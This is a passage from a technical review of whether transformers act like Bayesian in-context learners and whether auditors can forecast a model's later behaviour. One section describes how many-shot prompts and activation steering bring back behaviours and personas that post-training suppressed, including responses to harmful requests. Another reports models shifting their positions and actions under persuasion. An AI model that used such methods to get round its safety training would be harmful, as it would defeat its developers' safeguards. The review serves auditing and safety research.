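$m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $d$ is the number of dimensions in an example, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the ideal prediction depends on the context. More features reduce the first term but require more data to keep the second small. With the best choice of $m$, the sum of these two terms shrinks as $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 1$, halving this sum takes four times as much data when $d = 2$ and 64 times as much when $d = 10$. The last term depends only on the number of prompts, each of which has its own function, so longer prompts can't make up for too few tasks.

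The bound is weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. It assumes that training finds the best fit, and it applies to a simplified transformer that averages the features of all examples with equal weight. Repeating every example in the context would not change this network's prediction, whereas a Bayesian would move further from the prior.

A second theorem concerns the posterior variance when the tasks come in several types, such as linear and non-linear functions. If the true type has prior probability $\alpha_\star$, the cost of not knowing the type after $k$ examples is at most a constant times

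$$\frac{1-\alpha_\star}{\alpha_\star}\, e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\,e^{-Ck}$$

$T$ is the number of types, $D$ is the smallest average evidence, in log-odds, that an example gives against any wrong type, and $C$ also depends on how variable that evidence is. In Example 1, the prior odds are 9 to 1 and $D$ is 0.339, so the first term falls below one after 13 observations, twice the 6.5 pulls it takes for the average log-odds to reach zero. But the theorem requires every example to be informative on average. In Example 2, pulls of arm 1 are not informative on average, and an agent that chooses its own actions may make many of them.

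Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a standard GPT-2-type transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. Its error closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor, and after a few examples it approached that of a predictor given the function type. A formula based on the bound explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3% and 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence for the bound than it looks, because both $N$ and $p$ varied in the data.

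### When the network's prior is not the training prior

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks use their training tasks as the prior. Each task was a vector $w$ of eight weights. The network received up to 16 inputs $x$ with noisy targets $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$ and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ weight vectors from a normal distribution before training, then trained the network only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time.

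This design allows two Bayesian predictors. One has the list of $M$ vectors as its prior and averages them by how well they fit the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} P\big(w^{(i)} \mid \text{examples}\big)\, w^{(i)}, \qquad P\big(w^{(i)} \mid \text{examples}\big) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The other has the full normal distribution as its prior. Its estimate is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small:

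$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The list predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a perfectly trained network would match it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched it and performed poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the list predictor could.

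More training data on the same tasks brought the network closer to the list predictor when there were up to 16,384 tasks, and closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. In a standard run with 32,768 tasks, the network was trained on each task about 3,900 times, so lack of exposure can't explain why it didn't memorise them. Its training loss was somewhat higher than memorising would have given, but it could learn tasks that weren't in its training data.

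Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian *with respect to the pretraining tasks*. Ridge regression is Bayesian with a broader prior, so a posterior forecast could still work if the forecaster used that prior. But the threshold for a new kind of task isn't known in advance. It was about 2,900 tasks for a smaller network, and it fell with stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The DPT of Lee and colleagues generalised to new goals in Dark Room after training on only 80 goals.

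Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two strategies in regression, in classification, and in a task where the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. They call the predictors *memorising* and *generalising*, and model the network's output as a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{output} \approx \omega \cdot \text{memorising} + (1-\omega)\cdot \text{generalising}$$

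In their account, pretraining sets the weight $\omega$ by trading off loss against complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but requires the network to store every task. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the network first learns the simpler generalising strategy, then switches to memorising once the reduction in loss outweighs the extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues report that their model, which has three fitted parameters, predicts the network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they didn't use for fitting. It also predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

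The two strategies can make the same prediction now and imply different drift. Suppose a network was trained on only two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and the trainer drew these rates uniformly between 0 and 1. After five heads in ten flips, both strategies give heads a probability of 50%. One more head raises the memorising strategy's prediction to 68% but the generalising strategy's to only 54%. As of the ten flips, the memorising strategy implies that its prediction will eventually settle at 20% or 80%, while the generalising strategy implies a final value around 50%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A forecaster who uses the wrong prior would get the average right and the spread badly wrong. Two checkpoints from the same training run could also need different forecasts, if one memorises and the other generalises.

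### Tests against a known posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks in which the exact posterior is known at every step and there are far too many possible hidden rules to memorise. In one task, the network receives pairs from a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols. The $k$th output is equally likely to be any of the $21-k$ unused symbols, so an ideal prediction has an entropy of $\log_2(21-k)$ bits. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of predictions from a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average.

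In another task, the network tracked a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Its average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations, 0.0125 at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50. A feed-forward network of the same size but without attention had an error of about 0.4 bits.

These two tests don't measure how a network weighs noisy evidence against a learned prior, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The mapping task has no noise, and each sequence in the hidden Markov task begins with the model's own probabilities. The regression task, with three unknown weights and six noisy examples, is closer to a bandit. The average divergence from the exact prediction in that task was 0.034 nats, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.13.

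Some of the reported precision is also doubtful. For the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues give an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to 0.0074 for that divergence, so at least one of the figures seems to be wrong. A second transformer of almost the same size, which they used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the first transformer's error. How closely a transformer matches Bayesian predictions evidently depends a great deal on the details of the network and its training.

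In one experiment, they trained a variant with attention disabled in the last two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 at 50, out of a possible 2.32. An auditor who tested this network only at the training length would not have seen the error grow in longer contexts.

#### Predicting responses to interventions

Feder and Urbanke tested whether an exact Bayesian predictor can forecast how a trained network behaves under conditions absent from its training. In their main experiments, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values. The two values follow separate Markov chains, so the next value in each chain depends only on the current one. Each training sequence has newly drawn transition probabilities. Losses are measured in bits per token above the loss of a predictor that knows these probabilities.

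The first intervention shuffled the token labels, so the sequence no longer split into two independent chains. Berk's result implies that a Bayesian with the training prior can only fit the closest pair of chains, so its excess loss should level off at 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian and 2.309 bits for the transformer.

The second intervention replaced the transition probabilities after 256 tokens. The transformer's loss jumped and then slowly recovered, closely matching the loss of the Bayesian predictor, which assumes a fixed source. This is good evidence of context inertia in a trained network, although the network predicts tokens and doesn't choose actions.

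| Quantity | Bayesian value (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving over 256 coin flips from training on two possible coins instead of all | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Excess loss 1,024 tokens into a sequence with shuffled labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Added loss when both chains change, from doubling the loss for one | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Saving from using the order of tokens, after 64 tokens | 0.262 ± 0.027 | 0.263 ± 0.028 |

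The doubling in the third row is weak evidence, because any predictor that treats the two halves separately and in the same way would produce it. For the last row, Feder and Urbanke used a different source and trained a second transformer on shuffled sequences, so that it could learn how often tokens occur but not which token follows which. The difference in loss between the two networks measures how much token order improved prediction.

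Network size mattered when the structure was harder to find. In one source, the assignment of labels to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor whose prior leaves out the pairing and far from the 0.038 bits of one whose prior includes it. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits. A small network can therefore behave roughly like a Bayesian with a cruder prior than its training data would justify, whereas the regression networks behaved as if they had a broader one.

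### Algorithms that only look Bayesian

A rival account is that transformers run ordinary learning algorithms in context, and that these only resemble Bayesian inference. Wakayama and Suzuki cite several papers showing that simplified transformers can perform least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent steps.

The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Above the threshold, further training on a fixed list of tasks moved them away from the Bayesian answer for that list, although that answer would give a lower training loss. A theory that derives the network's behaviour from its training distribution needs a further assumption to explain this, such as a bias towards simple solutions. Falck and colleagues found that language models failed martingale tests, which also supports this view.

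However, we can't tell from the regression results whether a network runs ridge regression or averages over tasks. Ridge regression gives exactly the posterior mean under a normal prior, and these networks output a single number, so there is no predicted spread to compare with the posterior's.

Both accounts can also be true of the same network. As Feder and Urbanke explain, exact Bayesian prediction often reduces to collecting a few statistics and applying a fixed formula. For a coin with a uniform prior, the formula is

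$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{flips so far} + 2}$$

A network that has learned this formula makes perfect Bayesian predictions without representing a distribution over coins. Matching the exact posterior on one task also does not guarantee a match on another. Agarwal and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step. It came within 0.009 bits of the exact posterior on the mapping task, where it only had to remember which symbols were used. On the hidden Markov task it was off by 0.41 bits, no better than the network without attention.

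Which account is right doesn't matter for forecasting as long as both predict the same outputs. Their predictions can differ on contexts unlike those in training, where a forecaster who relies on the posterior assumes that the network's shortcut still agrees with it.

### Reading the prior from an empty context

The simplest way to find an unknown prior is to run the network on an empty context. This takes a single pass, but the output means little unless the training data included predictions from an empty context.

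For a DPT, the empty-context output gives a prior over best *actions*, which is less informative than a prior over tasks. An ideal DPT is equally likely to pull arm 2 at first in Examples 1 and 2 but learns far more slowly in Example 2, so the empty-context output is the same in both cases. An auditor also needs the outputs after various short contexts, which show how much each reward changes the belief.

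### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues recover the whole distribution by having the network continue a sequence many times. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, comes from earlier work in Bayesian statistics. For a network that predicts coin flips, it works as follows.

1. Start from a context of $\ell$ flips, or from nothing to recover the prior.
2. Sample the next flip from the network's prediction, add it to the context, and repeat until there are $N$ new flips.
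3. Record the share of heads in the whole sequence.
4. Repeat from the same starting context and plot the recorded shares.

A Bayesian that generates its own data gradually becomes convinced of one coin, just as the agent in Example 1 settles on a task under its own predictions. That coin is a random draw from the Bayesian's initial belief, so the plotted shares approximate the network's belief about the coin. After 5 heads in 32 flips, with a uniform prior, the exact posterior for the probability of heads has a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Samples from a trained network followed this posterior closely.

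Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains. For regression, they supplied random inputs, let the network generate the targets, and fitted the regression weights by least squares. In networks trained on four or eight tasks, the method recovered the training tasks as the prior and the right posterior from familiar contexts. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising posterior to the generalising one. With 32 regression tasks, the recovered posterior first approached the generalising posterior during training and later the memorising one, as in the earlier studies.

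They argue that such a readout can distinguish beliefs that give identical predictions. This is true if the predictions match in a single context, as they do for the two strategies after five heads in ten flips, but not if they match in every context. The predictions after every possible context fix the probability of every sequence, and for exchangeable data (where order carries no information) those probabilities determine the prior. The method's advantage is that it summarises many contexts at once.

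The method needs a network that predicts observations, and its predictions must eventually settle down as they would for exchangeable data. They would do so if they formed an exact martingale, but the predictions of trained networks often don't. Weaker conditions are enough in theory. Aswadi and colleagues cite work in which TabPFN violated one of these too, yet intervals built from its continuations still contained the truth about as often as they should. They didn't verify any of the conditions for their own networks and relied instead on agreement with the known answer, a check that isn't available to someone who doesn't know the prior.

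In their own regression experiment, the belief recovered from a context that fitted none of the eight training tasks matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. They couldn't tell whether the network held some third belief or the method had failed. Short continuations also make the result less precise, since 100 generated flips introduce random variation of up to five percentage points in each recorded share.

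A standard DPT can't be used this way because it doesn't predict rewards. Variants with a reward output can, but a bias in that output would make the result wrong. In Example 2, the suspected bias in DPT′'s rewards would lead to an inferred prior of 100% on B, even though the network acts on a prior of 10%.

### Probes of internal activations

An experimenter can look for the belief inside the network with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) fitted to a known quantity. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. An observer's belief about the hidden state can be plotted as a point in space, and for one of their processes, the points reached after all possible sequences form a fractal. A linear projection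 of the final activations closely reproduced this fractal.

Agarwal and colleagues used probes to find where a network updates its uncertainty. They fitted a probe for the posterior's entropy to the activations before each part of a layer, then applied the same probe to the activations afterwards. Its accuracy improved most after the feed-forward parts, and the authors conclude that these parts do most of the numerical computation while attention retrieves the relevant information. The probe shows where the entropy becomes easier to read, which is not enough to establish that conclusion.

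Probes are a poor way to discover an unknown prior, because the experimenter needs the true posterior to fit them, as Aswadi and colleagues point out. Trying several candidate priors doesn't always help. With two tasks, raising the prior on one from 10% to 50% adds 2.20 to its log-odds after every context. A linear probe's constant term absorbs this difference, so a probe for the log-odds would fit equally well under either prior.

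A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the belief, not that the network acts on it. To check whether the network does, an experimenter would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the action probabilities change as the altered belief implies.

A probe would be most useful for a DPT where the output doesn't reveal the whole belief. If arm 1 is best in two tasks but has a different reward rate in each, the action probabilities don't show which task is more likely under the agent's belief, although this affects how the agent will respond to later rewards. A probe could show this if the network represents it. But both tasks have the same training label, arm 1, so training puts little direct pressure on the network to distinguish them.

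## Belief-based forecasts tested on language models

The published attempts to predict later behaviour from accumulated evidence use language models, not DPTs. The evidence is usually a series of worked examples in the prompt, and the behaviour is the probability that the model gives a particular answer.

Researchers use "predict" to mean three different things. The first is fitting a curve to measurements at all the context lengths of interest. The second is extrapolation, which means fitting the curve to short contexts and then comparing it with behaviour in longer ones. The third is applying the fitted parameters to a prompt, question or intervention that wasn't used in the fit. An auditor who can test only short contexts needs at least extrapolation, and a curve that fits well may still extrapolate poorly.

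### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for a Bayesian that reads $n$ identical examples of one task. With a single rival task, the probability of the next example is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors on the demonstrated task and its rival, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of an example under each. The learning efficiency $K$ allows one example to count as more or less than one Bayesian update. The log-odds of the demonstrated task are

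$$\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

so every example adds the same amount. With a prior of 1%, $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.1$ and $K = 0.1$, each example adds 0.22, and the model reaches even odds after 21 examples.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula where the prior is known by training small transformers on artificial text from five equally common hidden Markov models. They compared the formula with a power law, a power law with an upper and lower limit, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of $n$. The table gives the root-mean-square error divided by the average measured probability.

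| Curve | Toy models, whole curve | Toy models, extrapolated from the first 5% | Real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian, 16 parameters | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Bayesian, 31 parameters | 0.0269 | 0.1820 | – |

The 31-parameter version has a separate probability for every pair of tasks. It fits the whole curves almost as well as the best-fitting law but has by far the largest extrapolation error. The simpler Bayesian law has the worst fit of the five but the smallest extrapolation error.

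The Bayesian law's lead shrinks when it is fitted to more of the curve. Even when Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 10%, the power law had a lower error than the Bayesian law for networks with 8, 12 and 16 layers. When they fitted the first half, the Bayesian law was best only for the three-layer network. A prior and a constant rate of evidence seem to be most useful as constraints when there are too few data to show the curve's shape.

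The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be for five equally common sources. $K$ was higher for longer examples, which contain more information. These results make it more plausible that the parameters measure what they are named for, at least in toy models.

#### When suppressed behaviour returns

In post-training, the stage after pretraining, developers make some of a model's behaviours more likely and others less likely. A prompt with enough examples of a suppressed behaviour can bring it back. In the Bayesian account, this happens if post-training lowered the behaviour's prior probability without removing what the model had learned about it.

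Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their toy models on one of the five sources. A little fine-tuning changed the fitted prior a lot but left the probabilities of examples mostly unchanged. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. A second method, which trains the model to prefer one output over another, also changed the probabilities of examples, even for the favoured source. With enough of this training, all the curves fitted poorly.

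The researchers then tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and a set of harmful requests. According to the abstract, the Bayesian laws "accurately predict the conditions" under which suppressed behaviour returns. But for these models, the researchers fitted the curves to the first 90% of each context window, which already included any return of the behaviour, so the evidence that the laws extrapolate comes from toy models. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, although the logistic curve was significantly better than the Bayesian one.

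One study compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and concluded that tuning only lowers the prior, but the fitted parameters don't clearly show that the prior is all that changes. On the three personality tests, $K$ was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in the tuned model, and $P^+$ was close to 1 instead of about 0.6. A forecaster who took the untuned model's parameters and changed only the prior could therefore be wrong about when the behaviour returns.

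### Sub-linear evidence and activation steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped the assumption that every example counts equally. They also included activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Their vectors are the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts. For $N$ examples and a steering strength $m$, the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour are

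$$\ell = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. The prior log-odds are $b$, the effect of steering is $a$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. If $\alpha$ is zero, evidence adds up linearly, as in the law of Arora and colleagues. A larger $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. The formula predicts a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when one plots the probability against $N^{1-\alpha}$. Steering shifts the curve, and the crossover to even odds comes at

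$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The main experiments used five personas that models rarely adopt unprompted, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. Each example was a question about whether the model would make a given statement, followed by the answer that fit the persona. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and averaged over 100 random prompts for each combination of number of examples and steering strength.

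They fitted the four parameters to some steering strengths and predicted the probabilities at the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover point. The overall correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It fell to 0.87 for personas that the model already tended to adopt. In a different task, where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for sentences, the correlation was 0.96.

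These forecasts are for steering strengths held out of the fit, but they are an easy test. Between −1 and 1, the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength usually had close neighbours in the fit. The fit also included every context length, so the study doesn't test extrapolation to longer contexts. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error. The main results also don't compare the Bayesian curve with any other, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the Bayesian form and how much from the smoothness of the data.

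The formula also has limits. Very strong steering pushed the models' answers towards 50%, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. The formula fit averages over prompts better than it fit the raw data, so an auditor could trust it more to predict average behaviour across many deployments than behaviour in a single one.

#### What the exponent does to a forecast

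Two hypothetical models both have a prior of 1%. Each example adds 0.22 to the log-odds in the first model, while $N$ examples add a total of $0.49\sqrt{N}$ in the second, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. After five examples, both beliefs are 2.9%, and they never differ by as much as half a percentage point before then, so an auditor with only five examples would need very precise measurements to tell the models apart. But the linear model reaches even odds after 21 examples and the square-root model after 88.

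The exponent also affects how much a lower prior delays the crossover. If post-training reduces the prior from 1% to 0.1%, the crossover moves from 21 to 31 examples in the linear model and from 88 to 199 in the square-root model.

#### Why evidence might count sub-linearly

An exact posterior over independent, equally informative examples would have $\alpha = 0$, because each example multiplies the odds by the same factor. Bigelow and colleagues obtain their exponent from earlier measurements in which a language model's loss on the $n$th example fell roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. Adding up these losses gives

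$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

They use this sum to discount the evidence. The exponent therefore comes from observed behaviour rather than Bayes' rule, and the derivation does not explain why the discount occurs.

One possibility is that the network does not use all its evidence. Coin-toss experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) support this. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of 64 tosses, its prediction resisted new evidence only as much as an ideal belief based on 17 tosses would. This resistance hardly grew beyond 32 tosses.

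A perfect Bayesian can also show diminishing returns if the examples are not independent under the rival hypothesis. Suppose the rival to "always answers in persona" is "answers in persona at some unknown rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1". Under this rival, $N$ matching answers in a row have probability $1/(N+1)$, so the evidence against it is $\log(N+1)$, which is 2.4 after 10 answers and 4.6 after 100. If each answer instead had an independent 1/2 chance of matching under the rival, the evidence would be 6.9 after 10 answers and 69 after 100.

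Averaging can have a similar effect, because converting the average belief to log-odds gives a smaller value than averaging the log-odds directly. In Example 1, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.339 per pull, but the average beliefs after seven and 20 pulls imply gains of 0.33 and 0.21 per pull. Fitting the formula to these averages would make evidence appear sub-linear even in an exact posterior sampler. Bigelow and colleagues' examples all agree with the persona, so their data contain less noise of this kind, but the prompts still differ in how informative their questions are.

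The three explanations imply different forecasts for a single deployment. If the network loses evidence, each run will change slowly. If averaging causes the effect, individual runs will switch at different times, and each switch can be sharper than the average curve.

### Inference or copying

A sigmoid in context length doesn't show that a model is comparing hypotheses, because the model could also improve by copying. Its attention heads could find earlier occurrences of the current word and repeat what followed. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in Llama-3.1-8B.

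They used random walks on two graphs, a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 16 nodes, with an English noun for each node. The model reads a walk as a list of nouns and has to predict a neighbour of the last one. In some contexts, segments from the two graphs alternate at random. For graph $k$ with a share $\rho_k$ of the context, the fitted accuracy is

$$p_k = p_{0,k} + (q_k - p_{0,k})\,\sigma\!\left(b_k + \gamma_k (\rho_k N)^{1-\alpha_k}\right)$$

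where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $p_{0,k}$ and $q_k$ are the accuracies before and after the transition. The prior $b_k$ falls with the number of bits needed to list the graph's edges, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted this curve on some walks and evaluated it on others from the same conditions. It scored better than a simpler version, in which both graphs share one curve, on standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which they interpret as a bias against complex structures. They tested only two graphs, however, so the lower prior could reflect any other difference between them. In one of the two vocabulary conditions, the baseline prior also hit the limit of its allowed range. The transition for the grid came later as the ring's share increased, but this would happen to any learner,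 because the context then contains fewer steps on the grid.

The causal tests give better evidence about what the model uses. In activation patching, the researchers ran the model on a walk from one graph and replaced its activation at the last position with the activation from a walk on the other graph. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch to the other graph's neighbours, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. Patching in late layers also raised the scores of neighbours whose links had not appeared in the receiving context. But those links could have appeared in the context that supplied the activation, so the transferred signal might still come from copying.

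Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved predictions 45% of the way to the other graph, whereas random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This shows that a general "grid or ring" direction influences the output. The direction had much less effect on predictions of links the model hadn't seen, although a model that had inferred the whole graph should predict those links too.

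At an even mixture of walks, the researchers could recover both graphs from separate directions in the activations. But their measure of how closely the activations follow the ring's structure, where lower is better, worsened slightly from 0.785 to 0.828 with more context. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with some inference about structure. A forecaster can use the fitted curve for more walks of the same kind whether the model copies or infers. But copying and inference imply different predictions for links absent from the context, and the curve doesn't distinguish between them.

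### The same answer with different amounts of evidence

If a belief concerns just two fixed tasks and every example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, a forecaster needs only the current log-odds. If evidence grows sub-linearly, the forecaster also needs to know how many examples the model has already seen. For instance, suppose one copy of the square-root model above, with its prior of 1%, reaches a belief of 50% through 88 examples, and another reaches it through steering alone. Adding ten examples then raises the first copy's belief to only 56%, but the second's to 82%.

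Li and colleagues studied this problem with coin tosses and a uniform prior, for which the ideal prediction is known exactly. The predicted chance of heads is 50% after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. Another head raises the first prediction to 60% and the second to 51%. They call the prediction the *content* of the belief, and its *weight* is the number of observations it is equivalent to.

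To measure the weight, they vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence, $\pi$, and in $m$ new tosses, $\kappa$, and fit

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ measures how much the old evidence still influences the prediction, and $S$ measures how much the new evidence influences it. An ideal observer gives the old evidence a weight equal to the number of old observations, whether it reads every toss or a summary of the counts.

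The tests covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When the models gave estimates without writing out any reasoning, they weighted 64 coin tosses as if they were 20 to 53 observations when given the full record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the question. Qwen3.5-397B treated the same summary as 9 observations when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, and as 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

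These errors can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance of heads and then sees 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. If its estimate is based on 64 observations, it should rise by about 5 percentage points. The rise would be 16 points if the estimate were based on 9 observations, and 2.4 points if it were based on 151.

Li and colleagues also selected records and summaries that produced nearly equal estimates and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based estimate. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one, and in Qwen3-32B both moved equally. A single correction factor for summaries therefore wouldn't work across models.

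Reasoning removed most of the problem. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, the 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether presented as a record or a summary. The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong, so an auditor could use the reasoning text to improve the forecast. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the record's weight.

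The experiments also limit Bigelow and colleagues' interpretation of steering as a change of prior. Bigelow and colleagues apply the steering vector throughout, and Li and colleagues agree that such steering acts as a constant offset. But when Li and colleagues added a vector only once, at the end of the old evidence, 16 new tosses removed most of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An unrelated passage of the same length did not, so the loss came from the new evidence and not just from distance from the vector. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted about as well as a belief based on real tosses.

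Li and colleagues fixed seven predictions based on the smaller models before running the 27- to 32-billion-parameter ones. Predictions about what influences the weight held in five of six cases, but predictions about the form of that influence held in only three of eight. This is a stricter test than leaving out one steering strength, and the result suggests that forecasters should measure each model separately.

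### From a belief to a decision

Even a correct forecast of a model's belief is useful only if the belief determines what the model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on three questions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher outcome. For each question, they gave a model 500 cases and asked for 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

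Their statistical model gives each case a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a decision that the model should make only above a threshold $\tau$, the probability of acting is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\big]$$

where logit is the log-odds of a probability. A large $\beta$ means that the model almost always acts above the threshold and almost never below it.

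Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number $z$ from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions. For framings of the decision and whole domains left out of the fit, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

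This is the strongest evidence in these studies that decisions in a new condition can be predicted, and it supports the step from belief to action. It doesn't test how beliefs change as evidence accumulates, because each case comes with a fixed description. A single number may be enough to predict current decisions even if it omits the weight that determines later ones.

The stronger models also came closer to acting on a threshold, whereas a posterior sampler's action probabilities change in proportion to its beliefs. As the belief of a model that acts on a threshold gradually changes, its decisions could stay the same for a long time and then reverse quickly.

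In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how models' stated positions and behaviour changed over longer interactions. They asked models for their positions on moral, safety or political questions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. To measure behaviour, they gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position.

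After a ten-round debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated position, at 40.0% and 24.9%. Under persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing later in the conversation. An auditor who watched only the stated positions would have concluded too early that the model had settled. The answers are random samples, so some would presumably change if the questions were just repeated, and a forecaster would need to know how often that happens to judge the size of the effect.

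Reading long texts also changed models' positions, by up to 27.2% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues tried to find the responsible evidence by removing 200 of the sentences most similar in meaning to each question, but this made no consistent difference. This is a serious obstacle for a formula that adds up evidence, because the forecaster doesn't know which parts of the text to count. The researchers didn't fit a curve or make a forecast.

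| Study | Fitting | Extrapolating to longer contexts | Predicting a new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Toy and real models | Toy models only | No |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Yes | No | Held-out steering strengths |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues | Yes, checked on new walks | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Measured weights | No | Larger models, with mixed success |
| Smolin and Wilder | Yes | No | New framings and domains |
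| Geng and colleagues | No | No | No |

### Agents that collect their own data

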